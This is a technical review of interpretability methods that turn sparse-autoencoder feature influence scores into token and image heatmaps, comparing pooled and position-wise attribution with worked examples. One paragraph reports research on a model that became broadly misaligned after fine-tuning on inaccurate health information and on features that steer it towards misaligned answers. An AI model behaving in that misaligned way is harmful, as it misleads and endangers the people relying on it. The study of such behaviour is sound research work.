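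Koh and Liang used nearly the same calculation in 2017. They computed $s$ once, took its product with the training gradient, and differentiated that product with respect to the training input to find which parts of the input mattered. Yu and colleagues replace the input with an SAE code and multiply the resulting derivative by the activations.

The table gives the time in seconds that Yu and colleagues report for one pair of a training example and a test example.

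| Step | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass on the training example | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Solving for $s$ | 1.68 | 3.49 |
| Computing $P$ | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Backward pass to the features | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Total | 2.17 | 4.44 |
| Total with one pass per feature | about 40 | about 60 |

The total time falls by a factor of about 18 for Llama and 14 for Qwen. The reordering alone gives a larger speedup, since on Llama it replaces a sweep over features that took about 35 seconds with two steps that together take 0.4 seconds. Most of the remaining time is spent solving for $s$ with an iterative method, which can be unstable when the Hessian has negative curvature. But $s$ depends only on the test example, so it can be computed once and reused for every training example, as Koh and Liang did. On these timings, each additional training example would then take about half a second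 on Llama.

At that speed, the full integral is also more feasible than when Yu and colleagues ruled it out as too computationally demanding. Each extra point on the path from zero would need another forward pass, another $P$ and another backward pass, which would again take about half a second. Averaging the derivative over a few points can help a great deal. In the logistic regression example, averaging it at the midpoints of four equal segments of the path gives a change of −0.13, close to the true −0.14, whereas the shortcut gave +0.26. This would be practical at least for the few training examples that end up as heatmaps.

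The faster method also weakens one reason for using a small SAE. Yu and colleagues chose 2,048 features over 16,384 for the OpenBookQA experiments, partly because calculating influence took more computation with more features, and partly because they wanted denser, more readable heatmaps. The smaller SAE separates features less well. Only 75 per cent of its feature pairs have a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value, compared with 98.67 per cent for the larger SAE, which is the figure they cite in support of the method.

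### Choosing which training examples to score

Two seconds per pair is still slow for a whole training set, so Yu and colleagues first keep only the 1 to 10 per cent of training examples whose gradients best match the test gradient. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, has about 9,000 training examples, so keeping 1 per cent leaves 90. At 40 seconds each, these take an hour, which matches the time per test question that Yu and colleagues report for their slower method. At 2.17 seconds each, they would take just over three minutes.

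The paper's main text defines this filter using the inner product of the two gradients, but the appendix uses their cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. The choice can change which examples the filter keeps. Suppose the test gradient has length 1, one training gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with it, and another has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The first ranks higher by inner product, 2 to 0.9, and the second ranks higher by cosine similarity. Examples that the model still gets wrong tend to have long gradients, so they tend to rank higher by inner product. Yao and colleagues use the inner product.

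Both versions leave out the Hessian. An example whose influence is large only after the curvature correction may be dropped before scoring, and its words would then not appear in any heatmap. Yu and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the filter's stability, but the appendix gives only the formula and the percentages kept, not how many influential examples the filter misses.

### Which sign means helpful

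The sign problem in *Correcting Influence* also affects individual features. The text associates positive scores with aligned gradients, but the formula gives aligned gradients negative scores. The minus sign is in every version of the feature formula in the paper, and an earlier manuscript by Yu and colleagues has the same formula and the same sentence about alignment.

A missing minus sign in the code could explain the star question's summed influence of $+44.27$, but so could the shortcut. If this figure is a sum of feature influences, its sign can differ from that of the whole example's influence, as in the logistic regression, even when the code follows the formula exactly.

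Anyone with the code could distinguish the two explanations by scoring a test question against an identical training example. The training example's influence as a whole is $-g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, which is negative whenever all curvatures are positive. A positive result would suggest a missing minus sign. If the result is negative but the example's feature influences sum to a positive number, the shortcut or the remainder is responsible.

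Yao and colleagues rank training examples by absolute influence, so their ranking does not depend on the sign convention. But few harmful examples are likely to reach the top, because their filter has already kept only the training examples whose gradients have the largest inner products with the test gradient, which are the most likely to help. The filter rarely keeps an example whose gradient points against the test gradient, however much harm that example did. The harmful examples that remain are mostly those for which the curvature correction reverses the sign of the influence.

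## Projecting feature influence back onto tokens

A feature's influence is one number for a whole training example, but most features fire on several of its tokens, so drawing a heatmap requires another step to set how strongly to colour each of those tokens. Yu and colleagues and Yao and colleagues appear to use different formulas to do this. On the same training example, the two formulas can highlight different words, and one can show a word as helpful while the other shows it as harmful.

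### Activation times influence

Yu and colleagues give their rule only in words. They colour each token by its dominant influential feature, "with intensity given by activation × influence", and rescale the result within each sentence. "Influence" could mean the feature's influence over the whole text or only at that token. It probably means the whole text, in which case the score for feature $j$ at position $t$ is

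$$C_{tj} = r_{tj}\, I_j$$

Here $r_{tj}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at position $t$, and $I_j$ is the feature's influence summed over all positions. This is a pooled projection because it adds up a feature's influence over the text before spreading it across the tokens.

The formula is a reconstruction, since Yu and colleagues do not print one, and only the code could show whether it is correct. The best evidence for it is their results matrix, which has one row per training example and one column per feature, but no dimension for token positions. Their timing tables also end with a step labelled "attribution & aggregation", which presumably sums over positions. Yao and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with *Correcting Influence*, write that the earlier method finds each token's attribution through "position-wise SAE activations", but they do not mention position-wise derivatives.

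### Keeping the derivative at each position

Yao and colleagues do print a formula:

$$A_{tj} = -\,r_{tj}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_{tj}}$$

$P$ is the product of the training example's gradient with the curvature-corrected test gradient. Its derivative at position $t$ is how fast $P$ would change if the feature fired more strongly at that position only. The values $A_{tj}$ sum over positions to $I_j$, so the attribution divides the feature influence exactly among positions. This takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that gives the feature influences already produces a derivative for every position.

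Suppose that one feature fires on "Earth" and "sky" in a training example, with these invented numbers:

| Token | Activation | Derivative of $P$ | Position-wise score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Earth" | 4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| "sky" | 1 | −2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 5 | | 2.4 | 12 |

Position-wise attribution gives "sky" five times the score of "Earth" because $P$ is much more sensitive to the feature at "sky". The pooled projection gives "Earth" four times the score of "sky", which is the ratio of their activations. The pooled scores also add up to 12, although the feature's influence is 2.4. The projection uses activation twice, first to calculate $I_j$ and then to spread it over the tokens, which makes the total $I_j$ times the feature's summed activation of 5. Dividing the scores by 5 would correct the total, but "Earth" would still score higher than "sky", at 1.92 to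 0.48.

Pooling can also give a token's score the wrong sign. If the derivatives are −1 at "Earth" and 3 at "sky", the position-wise scores are 4 and −3, so $I_j$ is 1. The pooled scores are then 4 and 1, and the negative contribution of "sky" looks positive. If the derivative at "sky" were 4, the two contributions would cancel and the pooled map would show nothing for this feature. If it were 5, $I_j$ would be −1 and "Earth" would get a pooled score of −4, although its position-wise score is 4. The same errors occur if every sign is reversed.

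Counting activation twice also makes it harder to compare features. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstructed hidden state unchanged. The derivatives halve, so the position-wise scores in the table stay at 0.4 and 2.0, but the pooled scores double to 19.2 and 4.8. Yu and colleagues choose each token's hue by its dominant feature, so this rescaling could change the hue even though it makes no difference to the model. Giving every decoder direction the same length would at least set a common scale, but they do not mention doing so.

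Other readings of "activation × influence" give different maps. If "influence" meant the position-wise score itself, the values would be 1.6 for "Earth" and 2.0 for "sky". That order is right in this example, but activation would still count twice. If "influence" meant minus the derivative at that token, this would be the rule Yao and colleagues use.

### What the pooled map leaves out

When the derivative is the same at every position, both formulas give a feature the same pattern of colour, apart from its overall strength. When the derivative varies, the pooled map of a single feature still shows only where the feature fires, and the feature's influence sets the sign and strength of the whole pattern. Feature 1338 in the star example would therefore stand out on the same words for any test question that gave it nonzero influence. A different question could change its prominence relative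 to other features, but could not move its colour from "Earth" to "sky". Position-wise attribution could move the colour, because the test gradient affects the derivative at each position.

This matters for another case from Yu and colleagues, in which the test question asks which object can serve as an electrical conductor and the most influential training example asks what flows when one conductor touches another. The heatmap highlights "one electrical conductor", "another electrical conductor", "flow" and "power", and they conclude that the influence is "localized to the mechanism-bearing phrase". If their map is pooled, the calculation measured only that the features were influential over the whole training example and fired on those words, not whether the first mention of a conductor mattered more than the second. They give a similar warning when discussing limitations, noting that the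 projection can blur cases where several correlated tokens activate one feature.

Derivatives are likely to vary between positions, because the same activation on two words can have very different effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how a feature active at one position can change what that position attends to elsewhere in the text in the next layer, and how strongly later positions attend to it. In a multiple-choice task scored only on the answer, a feature that fires early in the question can affect the loss only if attention carries its information forward.

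Researchers have already dealt with this problem in heatmaps for image classifiers. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, averages a feature's derivatives over all locations in an image and multiplies the feature's activation at each location by that average. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues that this forces each feature's part of the map to either match its activation pattern or invert it. HiResCAM instead multiplies activation and derivative at each location. *Through the Static* (2025), a study of malware images, explains that this preserves changes of sign and scale within the feature's map. Yao and colleagues use essentially the same product, with $P$ in place of the classifier's score for a class.

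Grad-CAM differs from the pooled projection because it counts activation only once. In the table above, its average derivative would be −1.05. With the minus sign included, this gives scores of 4.2 for "Earth" and 1.05 for "sky", so the order is still reversed.

### Where position-wise scores can mislead

A position-wise score is still a first-order estimate, so it has the same weaknesses as the feature influence it divides among tokens. Redundant tokens are a particular problem. Suppose $P$ depends only on a feature's strongest activation, so that $P = -\max(r_1, r_2)$, and the activations on two tokens are 4 and 3.9. The derivative is −1 for the first token and 0 for the second, so the position-wise scores are 4 and 0. But switching the feature off at the first token would change $P$ by only 0.1, because the maximum would fall to 3.9. The pooled scores of 16 and 15.6 show that the feature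 is active on both tokens, although the size of these scores is meaningless. Attention can behave somewhat like this when it concentrates on one of several similar positions.

A direct check would be to set a feature to zero at one token of the training example, recompute $P$, and see which map better predicts the change. Based on the timings Yu and colleagues report for Llama, this would take about a quarter of a second per token. Neither team reports this comparison, so for now the argument for position-wise attribution is mathematical. It is a strong argument for using the method to divide the feature influence, since the scores add up and keep their signs, but it does not guarantee that each score matches the effect of removing the feature at that token.

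### Colours on the test question

Yu and colleagues also colour the words of the test question, even though they split only the training gradient over features. They presumably multiply each feature's influence value from that split by the feature's activations in the question. They do not specify whether the influence values come from the top training example or from the average over the retained examples that they use to rank features for ablation. In either case, a strong colour on a test word means that a feature with influence in the training data also fires on that word.

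In one of their medical cases, the test question describes an eight-year-old with wheezing and asks which part of the airways is affected. The training example also describes severe asthma but asks for a classic physical finding. The map colours symptoms of breathing difficulty in both texts, which shows that the model represents them with some of the same features. This may help a reader see why the two examples are related.

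The heatmap does not show that the answer depends on the coloured symptoms, because the score includes no derivative with respect to the test question's features. Suppose a feature has an influence of 5 in the training example and fires with activation 3 on "wheezing" in the test question. Its pooled score at that word is 15, even if setting the feature to zero there would leave the answer unchanged.

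The map still has some basis in how gradients work. The gradient of a weight matrix depends on the matrix's input vectors, so a text where a feature is inactive produces little gradient on the weights that respond mainly to that feature. If the training and test gradients overlap on those weights, the feature is probably active in both texts. This is only a tendency, because the curvature correction mixes directions and later layers combine features.

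Splitting the influence over the test question's features would take a separate calculation:

$$B_{tj} = -\,r^{\text{test}}_{tj}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r^{\text{test}}_{tj}}\Big(g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{train}}\Big)$$

Here the training gradient stays fixed and the test activations vary. The score measures the feature's contribution, at that test word, to the estimated influence between the two examples. The slow step is now computing $H^{-1}g_{\text{train}}$, which would need repeating for each training example. This is practical for the few examples shown as heatmaps. Averaging the retained examples' gradients first would reduce it to a single solve.

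Yao and colleagues also show features on test images, in what they call a "test-conditioned view", and their figure captions describe the highlighted regions as activations. For a photograph of eye drops on a table, they show features for eyes, eye drops, a bottle and the wooden surface, though they acknowledge that the wood is not the main concept in the answer. The highlighting correctly locates the wood, but it does not show whether the model's caption depended on it.

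### Phrases and image regions

In the models that Yao and colleagues study, an image enters the sequence as tokens, one for each patch in a grid. Position-wise attribution gives each patch a score for each feature, and placing these scores on the grid produces an image heatmap. Text tokens get scores from the same formula.

Yao and colleagues then add up the scores within phrases and image regions. The score of feature $j$ for a phrase $Q$ or a region $G$ is

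$$A_{jQ} = \sum_{t \in Q} A_{tj}, \qquad A_{jG} = \sum_{t \in G} A_{tj}$$

Each region is a cluster of patches that lie near each other, connect, and attend to each other in the model. Every patch belongs to exactly one region, so the region scores add up to the feature's whole contribution from the image.

Grouping removes some detail that readers should probably not rely on anyway. In the worked example, a phrase containing both "Earth" and "sky" would score 2.4, and the heatmap would no longer show how that score divides between the two words. But opposite effects can cancel within a phrase, as they can over a whole text, so scores of 4 and −3 become a phrase score of 1. Totals also depend on the size of the group. A region of 40 patches scoring 0.1 each totals 4, more than the 3 from a region of three patches scoring 1 each, even though each patch in the smaller region has ten times the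 influence.

How the SAE is trained also affects how tidy these maps look. Yao and colleagues penalise features that spread over many regions. On a set of captioned photographs, their full method reduced the share of patches on which a typical feature fires from 31.2 to 8.3 per cent. They also train the SAE to use similar features for a phrase and its matching region, which is the region that the language model's attention links most strongly to the phrase. This training makes the features easier to inspect, but it also partly produces the compact patches of colour that match coloured phrases. Such a match is therefore weaker evidence about the training data than it would be with an ordinary SAE.

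A position-wise derivative is meaningful only if the SAE also works at each position separately. Yao and colleagues tested this with two other image-and-text SAEs, JSAE and SPARC, which learn from representations averaged over an image or text. Their features covered the whole image. Inserting these SAEs at every position raised the model's average loss from 1.85 to 9.46 and 12.69, while the SAE from MOSAIC raised it to 2.03. An influence score calculated through JSAE or SPARC would therefore measure influence in a model that no longer worked.

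Two details in the paper make its maps harder to interpret. The main formula sums the position-wise scores to get a feature's influence, but the appendix describes aggregating the derivatives over positions for the global calculation. If Yao and colleagues summed the derivatives before multiplying by activation, the total would no longer match the sum of the position-wise scores. In the worked example, the derivatives sum to −2.1 and the activations to 5, which gives 10.5 instead of 2.4. Also, according to the appendix, the visualisations use patch-level attribution maps, but the captions of several example figures describe the highlights as activations. One caption for influential training examples refers to "peak image activations". In such a figure, the examples and features are selected by influence, but the highlights show where the features activate.

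### The same product applied to the model's output

Researchers, including Guo and colleagues, also multiply activation by derivative to find which SAE features affect a model's output. These methods are useful here because researchers can test them by changing features and running the model again, though the methods do not trace training data.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GradSAE in *Beyond Input Activations*. At every token, GradSAE multiplies each feature's activation by the derivative of the output score, then averages the products over the prompt. They tested it on reading-comprehension questions that a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model already answered correctly. Setting the ten highest-ranked features to zero at every token reduced exact matches with the correct answer from 100 to 51 per cent. Doing the same with the top ten features by average activation reduced them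 only to 92 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the features in the top half by activation were also in the top half by GradSAE.

A second comparison shows what the derivative contributes. Shu and colleagues compared the top half of the features for different questions about the same passage. When they ranked features by activation, the sets overlapped by 90 per cent, because most of the text was the same, but when they ranked them by GradSAE, the overlap was 50 per cent. Activation mostly reflects what is in the text, while the derivative also reflects the question. A pooled influence map uses derivatives to weight the features, but it weights the tokens within each feature by activation alone.

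*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, by Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI, uses a variant of the product. For each token, they project the hidden state onto a feature's decoder direction, subtract the average projection over many prompts, and multiply by the derivative of the loss. They flip the sign so that features that make the completion more likely score positive. Because the baseline is an average, a feature can have a nonzero score at a token where its SAE activation is zero. They then average the scores over the prompt and take the difference between completions that show an unwanted behaviour and completions that do not.

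In one test, researchers used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They compared 35 pairs of completions and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. A second set contained the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More features in the first set could steer a model towards or away from misaligned answers. The strongest feature, which the researchers associate with provocative content, increased misalignment by 53 per cent when they added it to the aligned model.

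Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue that averaging over tokens and prompts reduces noise from particular choices of wording. This is a good reason to pool scores when ranking features, but the pooled score can't show which tokens to colour because averaging removes the differences between them. When they show text that activates the provocative feature, they state in the caption that the intensity of the green highlighting indicates activation. Readers therefore know that attribution selected the feature and that the colour shows only where it fires.

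Shu and colleagues changed each selected feature at every token, so their tests support derivative-based rankings of features but cannot establish which tokens mattered. *INTERVenE* (2026), which predicts medical events from patient records, keeps scores for individual tokens. It uses sparse transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoder enters the calculation through a term that always equals zero, so the model's predictions are unchanged but derivatives can still pass through the features. A similar term could in principle let influence heatmaps explain the original model without the errors that inserting an SAE introduces.

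### Sending scores back to the input words

Both influence projections leave the colour at the position where a feature fires. Another option is to follow the derivative further back, through the SAE's encoder and the model's lower layers, to the vectors that represent the input words. Colour could then move from "axis" to "Earth" if "Earth" made the feature fire on "axis".

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, take this route for models that classify patients from clinical text about Alzheimer's disease. They first give each SAE feature an importance score $\psi_i$ for the model's output, then calculate

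$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i\, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation and $x_k$ is one entry of the input embeddings. Each word's embedding has many entries, so a further rule has to combine their scores into one colour for the word.

The result depends on what $\psi_i$ is. If it is the derivative of the output with respect to the feature, the sum over all features is the ordinary chain rule, and $\Phi_k$ is the gradient of the output passed through the SAE. The features then drop out of the result unless the sum includes only some of them. If $\psi_i$ is activation times derivative, which is one of the six scores that Mamalakis and colleagues use, the sum gives extra weight to strongly active features. For a feature with activation 4, an output derivative of 0.5 and a derivative of 0.2 with respect to an input entry, the chain rule gives $0.5 \times 0.2 =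 0.1$, but using the product as $\psi_i$ gives $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. With the product, as in the pooled projection, rescaling a feature's activations would change the map.

The scores also measure sensitivity to small changes in a word's embedding, so unlike position-wise scores, they do not divide up a total. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that plain gradient maps are often noisy and do not pick out the relevant inputs sharply. This problem may be worse for Mamalakis and colleagues because they use the last of their model's 22 layers, so the derivative passes through every earlier layer.

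Their finished heatmaps come from a separate network rather than directly from raw gradients. This network is trained to produce explanations that stay close to a combination of six attribution methods while also scoring well on stability and sparseness. Adding the SAE made the network's explanations much less sensitive to small changes in the input, but it made almost no difference to the sensitivity of most of the purely gradient-based methods.

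The same method could work for influence. Continuing the backward pass of $P$ to the training example's word embeddings and multiplying each derivative by its embedding would estimate the effect of slightly rescaling each word's vector, much like the context map that Grosse and colleagues calculated in 2023. Following the derivative through one SAE feature at a time would give a separate map for each feature. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues do this, so a coloured token in their maps marks where a feature fired, which may not be the word that caused it to fire.

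## Where a feature fires and what made it fire

Both projections colour positions in a middle or late layer, where attention has already moved information between tokens, so the words that made a feature fire may be some distance from the colour. The mapping between influence and position is therefore exact only for positions in that layer, not for input words or patches, although Yao and colleagues write that their position-wise scores preserve "the exact mapping" between influence and each word or image patch. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a transformer for medical images, also notes that the location of an influential patch vector in the last layer does not necessarily show which image region is responsible for it.

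### How context reaches a full stop

Suppose a training example contains the sentence "The Earth rotates on its axis." In an attention step, the model compares the full stop's position with the positions it can see and gives each one a weight. It then computes a vector from each of those positions and adds their weighted sum to the hidden state at the full stop. If an SAE reads that hidden state straight afterwards, the encoder takes its dot product with the feature's encoder direction. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the feature's raw score splits by source. With invented numbers:

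| Source | Attention weight | Match with the feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full stop's own vector | | | −0.2 |
| "Earth" | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| "rotates" | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Encoder offset | | | −1.0 |
| Raw score | | | 3.0 |

The remaining attention weight of 0.2 falls on tokens that contribute nothing. The feature fires at 3.0 on the full stop, but without "Earth" and "rotates" its raw score would be −1.2 and it would not fire. A heatmap would colour the full stop, although the evidence is in "Earth rotates". In a deep model, information can also move in several steps, for example from "Earth" to "rotates" in one layer and then to the full stop in a later one, so the attention weights of a single layer may not show where the information came from.

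The full stop is a natural place for such information to collect because it is the first position with access to the whole sentence, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested how much models rely on punctuation by setting the hidden states at selected positions to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, the model still answered questions well when only full stops and question marks were left intact. Zeroing only those tokens made performance collapse. In a Gemma model, by contrast, punctuation was sufficient at layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary at any layer.

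Colour on a full stop may therefore be meaningful. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that commas, full stops and certain nouns can hold a summary of the sentiment expressed earlier, and that this summary sometimes matters as much to the model's output as the original phrase. The heatmap then correctly shows where the model stores the information, but not which earlier words supplied it. Other features may respond to the full stop itself. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) catalogues several with labels such as "sentence-final periods".

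A heatmap can also colour a noun because of the words before it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined features of Llama-3.1-8B using publicly released SAEs. One feature, labelled as covering topics related to coffee, fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Another, labelled as referring to drinks such as wine and coffee, fires mainly on whatever follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and does not fire on "coffee" by itself. A reader who saw "poison" coloured would probably not guess that "cup of" caused it.

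Nouns may be less prone to this than punctuation. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden state at each token of Wikipedia passages. Reconstruction worked best from determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. These results are averages over tokens, though, and one earlier word is enough to activate the feature on "Africa".

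### Tracing a feature back to image patches

The most direct study of how often features fire in a different place from their causes used images. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained an SAE at each layer of a CLIP vision transformer, a model that turns an image into vectors for comparison with text. To explain a feature's activation at one patch, they worked backwards from it through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's earlier layers, and scored each patch of the original image by how much it contributed. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

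The maps were made with AttnLRP, which passes scores back through the layers by dividing each activation among the inputs that produced it, with special rules for attention. A feature labeled "Despair" fires most strongly on a patch of background floor, while the map highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature reportedly fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seems at first to detect an open mouth, but it fires only if eyes and a nose are also present.

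Han and colleagues then looked through the first 100 features at each layer and marked those whose most active patches did not match the map. The few mismatches before layer 9 all came from the class token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image and has no location in it. Mismatches became more common in later layers and peaked at about 14 per cent at layer 22, near the end of the model. The features they found there included "three" and "knight in armour".

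Location was therefore a reasonable guide for roughly six in seven of the features Han and colleagues checked, even at the worst layer. But they judged the features by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective. They also checked the first 100 features, which are not the ones an influence method would select. If influential features tend to be more abstract than average, location could mislead for a larger share of them.

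To check the maps, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and inserted patches from the original one at a time, in order of importance. A good ranking should restore the feature's activation after only a few patches, so the curve of activation against patches inserted should have a large area under it. Ranking patches by the traced scores restored the activation faster than ranking them by where the feature fired, and AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP. Tracing gave a modest improvement even for features that fire close to their causes. Han and colleagues plot these results but don't state the areas in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with other work.

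The test is also limited evidence of causation. It shows that the chosen patches can activate the feature by themselves, but not that the feature depends on them in the full image. A few patches on a blank background are also unlike anything in the model's training data. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, uses more careful wording. It renames the method from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation", describes the maps as showing "attributional evidence", and reports that tracing "generally outperforms" ranking by activation.

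The follow-up reports that the most active patches for the "three" feature lie in seemingly arbitrary places. The traced maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. No single patch could contain the evidence in the first two images, so even a perfect map of where the feature fires would not explain why it fires.

### What carries over to text

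Language models use the same kind of attention to mix information between positions, so displaced features should occur in text too, and the "Africa" example shows that they do. A patch in the vision model can draw on any other patch, but the causal mask in a language model limits each word to itself and the words before it, so a reader who doubts that a coloured word made the feature fire needs to search only those words.

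The 14 per cent figure does not carry over to language models, which Han and colleagues leave to future work. None of the studies discussed here has counted how many text features fire away from their causes. Mamalakis and colleagues trace SAE features back to input words in clinical text, but they do not compare those words with where the features fire. An insertion test for text would also need a substitute for the blank image. Deleting words changes the position of every later word and often breaks the grammar, so replacing them with neutral words of the same length is probably safer.

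In the image heatmaps that Yao and colleagues produce, the patch where a feature fires may not be what made it fire, for two reasons. Models that take in images usually pass them through a vision transformer first, which mixes information between patches before the language model receives them. The language model's attention then mixes that information further.

### Features that respond to one word

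By contrast, some features fire on a single word and its variants. These single-token features are the easiest to read in a heatmap because the word they fire on is also what made them fire. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models depend on them. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three SAE families with different training methods. At each position where a single-token feature fired, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state and measured the change in the model's logit for that token, the raw score that determines how likely the model is to produce it next. They compared this change with the effect of removing other features of similar strength.

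In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the comparison features did. The table breaks this result down and also reports redundancy. To measure this, Cho and colleagues ranked possible next tokens directly from the hidden state and counted how often the token stayed within twice its original rank after they removed the feature.

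| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

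With LlamaScope, other features nearly always make up for the missing one. But these SAEs belong to different models from the GemmaScope ones, so the table cannot separate the effect of the SAE from that of the model. Comparisons within one model are more informative. On Gemma-3-1B, the share of features whose token kept its rank falls from 91 to 68 per cent when the SAE family changes. For the same tokens in the same models, removing BatchTopK features did more damage than removing GemmaScope ones. When Cho and colleagues changed only the activation function, the difference reversed, so other parts of the training recipe probably explain the original result.

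The effect of removing a feature depends on its depth in the model. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers, where features act on the output directly, lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Removing an early feature caused 7 to 16 times as much disruption in the layers that followed, which build on the information it supplies.

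These effects are often small. Only 13 per cent of the single-token features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent of those for numbers. The experiment measured whether the model would produce the same token next, but not whether it used the word to answer a question later in the text. Colour from a single-token feature therefore identifies the word that made the feature fire, but removing that feature may have little effect on the model's output. Single-token features are also uncommon in the layers where influence methods use SAEs. In GPT-2, 91 per cent of those Cho and colleagues detected were in the first layer.

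### Activations at the start of a text

Some activations are not caused by the text. Many models place a special marker at the beginning of every input, and Ronge and colleagues found features that fire far more strongly on this marker than on any word. A feature labelled as detecting the word "this" reaches an activation of 245 on the marker, and one labelled as covering monetary values reaches 156. Because of the causal mask, the marker's hidden state cannot depend on anything that follows, so a given feature has the same activation there in every training example, and the monetary feature's activation there cannot indicate that an example is about money.

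The marker can still affect the colours of real words. Suppose a feature fires at 150 on the marker, where the derivative of $P$ is −0.02, and at 3 on "dollars", where it is −0.1. The position-wise scores are 3.0 and 0.3, so the feature's total influence is 3.3. A pooled projection gives "dollars" a score of $3 \times 3.3 = 9.9$, of which 9.0 comes from the marker. Hiding the marker in the finished heatmap would leave that 9.0 in the score for "dollars". With position-wise scores, leaving out the marker before rescaling the colours removes its effect on the other words.

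Ronge and colleagues also found features that fire on more than 90 per cent of all tokens. One of these, with a label about climate change, fires on almost 97 per cent. Readers learn very little about such a feature from seeing it fire on a particular word, because it would have fired on nearly any other.

Delisle and Tan trace many of the extreme values to early feed-forward layers, which write very large numbers, called massive activations, into a few coordinates of the hidden state at a few positions. Those positions then attract attention from the rest of the text, largely regardless of its content. As a result, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in hidden states lay along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten language models they studied.

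Each model's SAE rebuilt this direction from between 38 and 106 features that partly cancel each other out, about 1 per cent of the features in use. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much damage removing each one caused, these features accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total damage. Most of that damage seems to come from breaking the cancellation rather than losing a concept. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

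Whether removing the first position is enough depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7 per cent, so the large values must also occur elsewhere in the text. Delisle and Tan did not test the smaller models from these two families that Yu and colleagues use. If those models behave similarly, removing the first token could clean up a Llama heatmap, but ordinary words in a Qwen heatmap could still be coloured because of large values that reflect the model's internal processing.

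Delisle and Tan offer two remedies. The first is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. The second, which needs no retraining, is to compute each feature's alignment with the dominant direction and exclude features above a low threshold from the ranking. This excluded at most 4 per cent of features, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 then had a match in another training run. Someone making a heatmap could apply the same filter before choosing which features to colour.

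### When location is a fair guide

Many SAE features depend on little more than the current token and its neighbours. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the features in a widely used set of GPT-2 SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. When they gave the model one token at a time, preceded only by the start marker, 76 per cent of the features at layer 8 of 12 responded to at least one token. The rest needed more context, and a minority did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

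Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to the training data. Short sequences such as "of the" occur far more often than any particular long-range pattern, so an SAE reduces its average error most by reconstructing them well. They also report that the last three tokens are usually enough to approximate the hidden state, even in later layers. If so, most coloured tokens in a heatmap should be within a word or two of whatever made the feature fire.

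There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Dooms and Wilhelm judged the approximation by cosine similarity, but Delisle and Tan report that a single direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in GPT-2, so two hidden states can look similar while differing in the content that matters. A feature that responds to a token in isolation may also respond to context in a particular sentence. Dooms and Wilhelm also found that small SAEs lack the capacity to give individual tokens their own features, and the SAE that Yu and colleagues used for OpenBookQA has only 2,048 features, compared with about 24,600 in the GPT-2 set.

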